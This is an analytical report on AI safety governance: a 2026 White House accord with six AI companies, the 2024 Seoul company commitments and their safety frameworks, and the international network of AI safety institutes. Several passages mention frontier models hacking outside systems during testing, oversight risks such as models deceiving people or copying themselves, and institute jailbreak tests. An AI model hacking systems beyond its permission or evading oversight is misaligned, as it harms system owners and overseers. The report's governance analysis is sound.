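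- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks especially at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
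- **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

If a model being tested breaks into another company's server, the controls should detect it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should notice if the team's explanation is poor. The committee should then hear about it from someone other than the managers who want to release the model.

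Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, but against standards they did not write. Under the accord, the checkers assess whether controls are operating "as intended". The company decides what each control is intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working perfectly. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help if those standards are demanding. Unlike the Seoul pledges of 2024, the four layers set no level of risk at which a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market.

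### "Morally binding", with deadlines

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". The accord is still voluntary. Companies that ignore it risk embarrassing a president whose administration can create problems for them, so his signature may add some political pressure, but only for as long as he cares about the subject.

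The Super Intelligence Force, an administration task force, now follows up on the accord. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, first reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. The force has 120 days from that date to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and runs its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other incidents. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

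The accord originally had no dates. The task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls |
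| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, convene independent directors to review compliance |

Companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check them against. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The committees may therefore have little to review at their first meetings except the company's own account. The board commitment is also worded more softly than the rest. In the White House statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim to" hold that meeting.

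The controls are meant to monitor models around "critical areas", but nobody had fully defined those areas, according to a report from the news outlet Semafor relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

Even so, the accord's dates make it easier to test than the 2023 pledges. By early February 2027, it should be possible to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met.

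### The two pledges compared

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 6 companies |
| Models covered | New generative models above the industry's or the company's best | Frontier models |
| Main risks | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias, loss of privacy, deceptive media | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to other systems |
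| Stage | Mostly before public release | Training and deployment |
| Who checks that companies comply | Nobody | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The 2026 accord covers fewer companies and fewer risks than the 2023 pledges, and it drops bias, privacy and watermarking. But it applies earlier in a model's development, which is probably its biggest improvement. In 2023 companies promised outside red-teaming for "major public releases", so a company could have kept that promise even if an untested model caused problems internally. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, before any release, and the new controls are supposed to cover that stage.

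Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord provides for auditors to check on the company. An auditor with access to staff and systems could see much of what Wang and colleagues had to guess at, including how well a company protects its weights. But the public may learn less. The 2023 signatories promised to publish information about their models, which is partly why outsiders could score them. Zuckerberg said that auditors would report to company boards, and none of the four layers includes publishing what they find. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a separate voluntary framework, which the administration agreed with leading companies in August 2026, is not public.

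Judged by the advice of Wang and colleagues, the accord does better on precision, because it now has dates, but poorly on public verification. It also repeats the old mistake of giving every signatory the same tasks. Nvidia, for example, is mainly a chip company. Its most important contribution to frontier AI is the hardware other companies use to train their models, but the four layers do not address that hardware.

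### The argument over self-policing

Critics object that the companies are policing themselves. The head of one company reportedly drafted the rules, each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, and there is no penalty for missing a deadline. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Alex Pascal's point about the race between companies also applies, since no company can end the race by improving its own controls, and one that slows down to fix a problem may fall behind the others.

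This view gained some support on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company can have capable safety staff and still ignore them. The accord partly addresses this problem by having the auditor and the internal team report to a board committee as well as to management, but this would work only if the directors were willing to overrule the chief executive.

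Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them, and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. He said law-enforcement and intelligence agencies would catch people who used the models for harm. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said that safety and innovation do not conflict.

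Another argument for the accord is speed, and it seems the stronger of the two. Congress had reached an impasse, and Johnson said that technical progress had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signature in about a week. A law with the same four layers could easily have taken years, leaving the companies without even these commitments in the meantime.

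The argument from complexity is weaker because the accord itself depends on outside auditors. If the auditors can understand the models well enough to judge a company's controls, a government agency could hire people with the same skills.

The two sides may be closer on what should come next than Sacks's remarks suggest. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

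### Why the pledges matter outside the United States

The companies sell their models around the world, so better control during training would also protect foreign users. Testing also matters to foreign organisations, because a model that gets onto the internet can break into a computer in any country.

Other governments have little influence over how the companies carry out the accord. The United States would be responsible for most of the outside evaluation that governments discussed at Bletchley, but its administration now lets the companies choose the evaluator. The EU can demand information under its AI Act, but most countries have no comparable law and would have to rely on auditors' reports that they may never see.

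American pledges can also influence agreements elsewhere, because companies that operate in many countries prefer to follow one set of procedures. Wang and colleagues point to a page on which Anthropic matches its practices to its promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit, many of which overlap. The G7's code of conduct of October 2023, for instance, includes security for model weights, which the White House signatories had promised three months earlier. Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 had already made the White House pledges. If the six companies now agree on common standards for internal controls, those standards could also spread abroad, whether or not they are good.

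## The Seoul commitments and declarations of May 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Companies made the strongest commitment there, promising to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they set themselves. Two groups of governments agreed to their own texts.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
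| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics. United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute. Canada: Cohere. France: Mistral AI. China: Zhipu AI. Added in February 2025: Magic and Nvidia (United States), 01.AI and MiniMax (China) |
| Seoul Declaration, with the statement of intent on safety science as an annex | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States; also the EU |
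| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States; also the EU |

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first 16 companies. The UK updated its list on 7 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, and MLex (2025) named the four additions that day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) lists the government signatories.

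The leaders' declaration had the same signatories as the Bletchley statement on safety testing. The ministers' statement had nearly the same signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign this time, though the EU's signature loosely covered Ireland, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

### Where China appears

China's government signed neither text. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended the summit in person, along with academics and companies, and joined the ministers' discussions on safety. The UK did not explain why China was missing from the list.

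China may have stayed out of the ministers' statement because the ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines through their safety institutes. It had also stayed out of the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", which China probably would not have signed. But that phrase cannot explain China's absence from the ministers' statement, which omitted it and which Saudi Arabia signed.

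The only Seoul text that Chinese companies signed was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax later brought the number to three. Of the 20 signatories, 11 are from the United States.

### What the leaders and ministers agreed

The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", which gave the summit a wider agenda than Bletchley's. They took note of the company commitments and, in the annex, set out their ambition for an international network of safety institutes.

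The ministers were more specific about danger. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration's wording about control had been much vaguer. The ministers did not mention the use of AI for cyberattacks, which the Bletchley governments had singled out. Cyberattacks later became the first danger for which OpenAI assigned a model its highest risk level.

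### The company commitments step by step

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the companies' commitments. The text uses the Bletchley definition of frontier AI but leaves out narrow systems, and the commitments apply only to frontier models. The companies first reaffirm eight "best practices", which are the eight White House commitments of 2023 in the same order. They then add eight new commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

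To manage risk, each company will:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models come to them.
3. Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.
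5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.

To be accountable, it will:

6. Assign responsibilities and enough resources to meet the first five commitments.

To be transparent, it will:

7. Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government.
8. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks and its compliance.

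The companies also agreed to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. The UK had requested this kind of capability-scaling policy before Bletchley.

A company should explain how it decided on its thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable, and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. An outsider should be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. But a company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the strength of its safeguards or by where people will use the model, so two companies can both comply with entirely different kinds of threshold.

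In the fourth commitment, companies promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company assesses for itself whether mitigations are sufficient.

In the preamble, the companies also state that their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish their reasons. Since the promise to stop is one of those commitments, a company can arguably drop it and still comply if it explains why.

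### How OpenAI set a threshold and reached it

One of OpenAI's models has now reached the highest level in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's criteria: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. For each category of danger, OpenAI then decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it.

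OpenAI staff test the model and send their findings, along with a report on planned safeguards, to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Leadership may accept whatever risk remains and may decide without the committee, but the board can reverse the decision.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. Two weeks later the company concluded that it was. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and continued to prepare the model for release.

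This was probably consistent with the Seoul pledge. A company that reaches a capability threshold needs more protection, but the risk becomes intolerable only if that protection is inadequate. OpenAI evidently judged its protection adequate, and no outsider had to agree with that judgment.

The threshold still had some effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI may have accepted much of that increase because of the breach, not only because of the framework. Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework while Astra approached the threshold. The rewrite could make the rules stricter or looser, and the Seoul text leaves that choice to the company.

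Meta defined its cyberattack threshold differently. In the version that Stelling and colleagues studied, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely" make it possible to break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. If a competitor's model could already do this, Meta could conclude that its own model was below the threshold, so it might accept a model that OpenAI would rate Critical.

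### The common thresholds that ministers planned

Common thresholds would have prevented this. The ministers at Seoul planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify these thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

The UK government announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' own wording did not promise that the thresholds would be shared or that anyone would adopt them. The ministers did not carry out even this weaker plan by their deadline, the Paris summit, which passed without common thresholds. The companies had promised to align their own thresholds with relevant international agreements, but there was no international agreement on thresholds.

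Part of the difficulty was technical. To set a threshold for biological weapons, for example, governments would need to know how much a given capability raises the chance of an attack. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more data. Stelling and colleagues later found that none of the 12 companies with frameworks had published estimates of how likely or severe its identified risks were. They suspect that good methods for this may not exist yet.

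### Who has published a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks in September 2024, before the deadline, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Magic was not among the 16 original signatories at Seoul, so only three of those companies had published a framework.

In March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, the research non-profit METR counted 12 of the 20 companies. The additions were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, though xAI had published only a draft. The number at the time of the summit may have been slightly lower.

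In December 2025 the total was still 12. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of these frameworks in 2025, and nearly all of those must have appeared by March. After the deadline, the remaining eight companies had little reason to hurry because nobody penalised them for being late.

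*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework. Five companies from other countries had not published one either. 01.AI and MiniMax have a partial excuse, since they joined only days before the deadline. Some of the eight may also feel that the pledge hardly concerns them because their models are well behind the frontier, but every signatory agreed to publish, and the text makes no exception for less advanced models.

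The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework. The institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had listed Zhipu's framework as published, but METR's list a month later contradicted this, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake. Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to the regulator.

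### DeepSeek, Alibaba and others outside the pledge

The UK government claimed in May 2024 that the 16 signatories represented "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was exaggerated even then, since Alibaba and Tencent had attended the Bletchley summit but did not sign at Seoul. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer then little known outside the industry, did not sign either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories with no published framework.

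They may still have some commitments, because Chinese companies have a separate set of AI Safety Commitments at home. METR lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how these mirror the Seoul pledge. The article's title names DeepSeek among the companies converging with Western ones.

Signing the commitments without publishing a safety framework seems to have made little difference, though the sample of four companies is very small. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded companies on their safety frameworks, among other things. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both got a D-. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both got an F.

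### What assessors found in the frameworks

In February 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company could publish a serious framework and still fail this test because of one missing element.

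Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, made the most detailed assessment. They scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave firm promises higher scores than statements about what a company "may" do.

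The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The scores look very poor, but they compare a very young practice with those of industries that have had decades to develop theirs. Stelling and colleagues judged only the commitments in the frameworks, so they could have underrated a careful company that publishes little or overrated one that ignores its own document. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

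A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal, especially in governance, without inventing new practices. G42 had a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic had an executive responsible for its framework, and OpenAI and Naver gave their boards a clear role. Most of the others had none of these.

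In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised specific examples of intolerable situations, but only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how a model could cause a catastrophe. The companies also promised thresholds that outsiders could check, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The definitions relied heavily on vague words such as "severe" and "acceptable". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

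The institute's 2026 index is broader and less exact. Its experts gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They also had information about how far companies had implemented their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta reported that most of their measures were working. The institute described implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after Seoul, but outsiders can't easily verify any of this.

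### Frameworks that companies later weakened

Several companies have loosened their frameworks since publishing them. xAI's case is the most troubling. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds and any commitment to outside testing. xAI may not have broken a promise, since the earlier document was only a draft, but removing the thresholds after releasing a model that exceeded them is hard to defend.

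Google DeepMind made subtler changes in the third version of its framework. It replaced a threshold for AI that doubled the pace of AI research with one for AI "substantially accelerating" it, with no number. The company also allowed itself to justify a release by arguing that its model would add little to the risk competitors already pose. If every company reasoned this way, all of them could release more dangerous models, and each could truthfully claim to have made only a small difference.

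Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but requires them to publish their reasons.

Anthropic made the most significant change to a safety framework and published its reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, was the first such framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions matched each level of capability with safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic (2026) released the third version on 24 February 2026, dropping the commitment to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

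The policy relies mainly on openness in place of the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with external reviewers to examine them. This version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was the policy's fourth update in less than five months. The public may learn more about Anthropic's models under the new arrangements than under the old ones, but the policy no longer includes the kind of stopping rule that made the Seoul pledge distinctive.

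The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But they would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously on terms everyone could verify. At Seoul, each company had promised to stop regardless of what the others did.

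### Whether self-set thresholds commit companies to much

People had reason to doubt the Seoul pledge from the start. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise made in Seoul to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

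The basic objection is that a company that sets its own limits can change them when they become inconvenient. The record since Seoul supports this. xAI removed thresholds that its model had exceeded. Competition led Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause, although such a promise should withstand competitive pressure. Eight companies missed the deadline to publish a framework and suffered no obvious consequences.

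Defenders of the pledge can reply that it was useful in other ways. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in May 2024 that it would speed up shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and support policymaking. These predictions have fared differently.

Most frameworks cover similar dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but their thresholds still differ, and the governments failed to agree on common ones.

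The prediction about public judgement has proved much more accurate. Stelling and colleagues could compare 12 companies on 65 points because each company had published a document on the same subject. Publication also exposed backsliding, such as Google DeepMind dropping a number from its threshold, which nobody would have known about if the number had not been public. But exposure is a mild penalty, and it did not stop any of the companies described above from making their changes.

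The strongest argument for the pledge is its influence on lawmaking. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU's code of practice has made frameworks part of compliance with the AI Act. Legislators could rely on a type of document that companies had already shown they could produce. The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for this, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks months earlier. But at the summit, companies on three continents promised to do what a few American developers were already doing, which made the practice harder to dismiss as impractical.

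If California can fine a company for breaking the rules in its own safety framework, the company's safest course is to write rules that are difficult to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy and written with the Californian and European rules in mind. Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the voluntary policy Anthropic had at the time.

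## The network of national AI safety institutes

The companies at Seoul promised to test their models against limits they had set themselves. Governments that wanted an independent check needed their own testers, and the UK and the United States had both announced safety institutes for that purpose in November 2023. The Seoul statement of intent called for a network of such bodies, and ten members launched one in November 2024.

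### What an institute can do without legal powers

Safety institutes test what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to bypass the model's safeguards and study how it behaves when it has tools and little supervision. If they test it before release, the company still has time to fix the problems they find. Institutes also write testing software and publish research on testing methods.

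Most institutes cannot demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the Network and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

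Companies have reasons to cooperate with government testing. Government testers may know classified details about weapons or hostile hackers that a company could not get elsewhere, and they may find faults before customers or criminals do. A company can also point to the test if anyone later accuses it of carelessness. But these incentives do not oblige it to act on the results.

### The British institute

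In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but the announcement narrowed its focus to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and dropped questions of bias and free speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office.

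Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting skilled staff despite paying less than companies do. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect. The software may matter as much as the institute's own tests, because institutes that share it can compare results more easily.

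### The American institute and its three names

The Biden administration placed the US institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for making AI systems more secure and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The center continued to study cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems. As in Britain, the new mandate still covered the most severe dangers but omitted many of the others.

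By October 2026 the US institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably follows from Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

The centre's other problems are more serious. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress had already begun asking why in August. The centre's budget is $10 million a year,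 about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was also planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be true, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered its findings.

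Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to developers, released DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

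The administration's unpublished August 2026 framework covers voluntary tests of the most advanced American models' hacking ability, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

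### One test before release

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute had similar informal arrangements. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October.

They examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. In most cases, the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

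The institutes published these findings on 19 November, four weeks after customers started using the model. The institutes did not judge whether the model was safe to release. Anthropic may have learned of the weakness earlier and taken it into account, but the published report does not show that the test changed the company's decision.

A later case shows an effect more clearly, although the product was already on sale. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Fixing a flaw costs a company much less than cancelling a launch, so institutes probably have most influence when they find specific flaws that engineers can fix.

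### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

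An administration official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another explanation: "Because they're American companies". The security concern is reasonable when a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, because defenders need time to fix them. It is less clear why a British government laboratory with a record of careful testing should also have to wait.

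The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

British access therefore depends on the consent of the US government as well as the companies. The UK was coordinating the Network at the time, but membership gave it no right to see the models. Stan quotes Bloomberg as calling the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Smaller institutes would have even less to bargain with.

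Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent evaluators, whom the national accreditation service could certify, and that it research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. This would make the institute more useful if the companies or the White House denied it access again. But other research cannot replace testing the newest models, which only their developers have.

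### The ten members of the Network

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST, however, describes the members as "ten countries".

The Network's membership differs slightly from the list of governments that signed the statement of intent at Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but are not individual members, though the EU's AI Office loosely represents them. Kenya joined the Network without signing the statement. France takes part both through the EU and through its own body, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA).

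At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator and in that role helps to shape the members' work on measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A coordinator can organise meetings and lead the drafting of guidance, but cannot require a member to run a test or share a result.

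The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members, so no others had joined in the network's first 20 months.

### Who is outside

India and China are the most important countries outside the Network. India had no safety institute when the Network began. Its government announced one in January 2025, with a central office coordinating work at universities and other research bodies. The Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, but India was still not listed as a member in July. Neither India nor the Network appears to have publicly explained why. India may be absent because it was not in the group that set up the Network. It had signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, but not the leaders' declaration or the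 annex from which the Network grew.

Chinese universities, laboratories and state-backed research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. Its founders describe it as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is closer to an association of existing bodies than to a government testing office, which could be one reason for excluding it from the network.

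Politics is probably the stronger reason for China's absence. China was also missing from the testing statement at Bletchley and from both government texts at Seoul. NIST says that the US centre takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", and a government with that aim is unlikely to welcome China as a member. Chinese developers make some of the best open-weight models, but China's absence means that the Chinese experts who know those models best have no part in the Network's tests.

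### The first joint test: one model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model that each team could run itself. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to discover anything new about the model's safety.

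They used two easy public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 asks questions about passages of text. Some SQuAD2.0 questions can't be answered from the passage, and a model loses marks if it invents an answer to them.

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% at first, 96.2% after corrections | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
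| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. After exchanging code and reading through the model's answers together, the teams found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. The gap almost disappeared after Singapore made the corrections.

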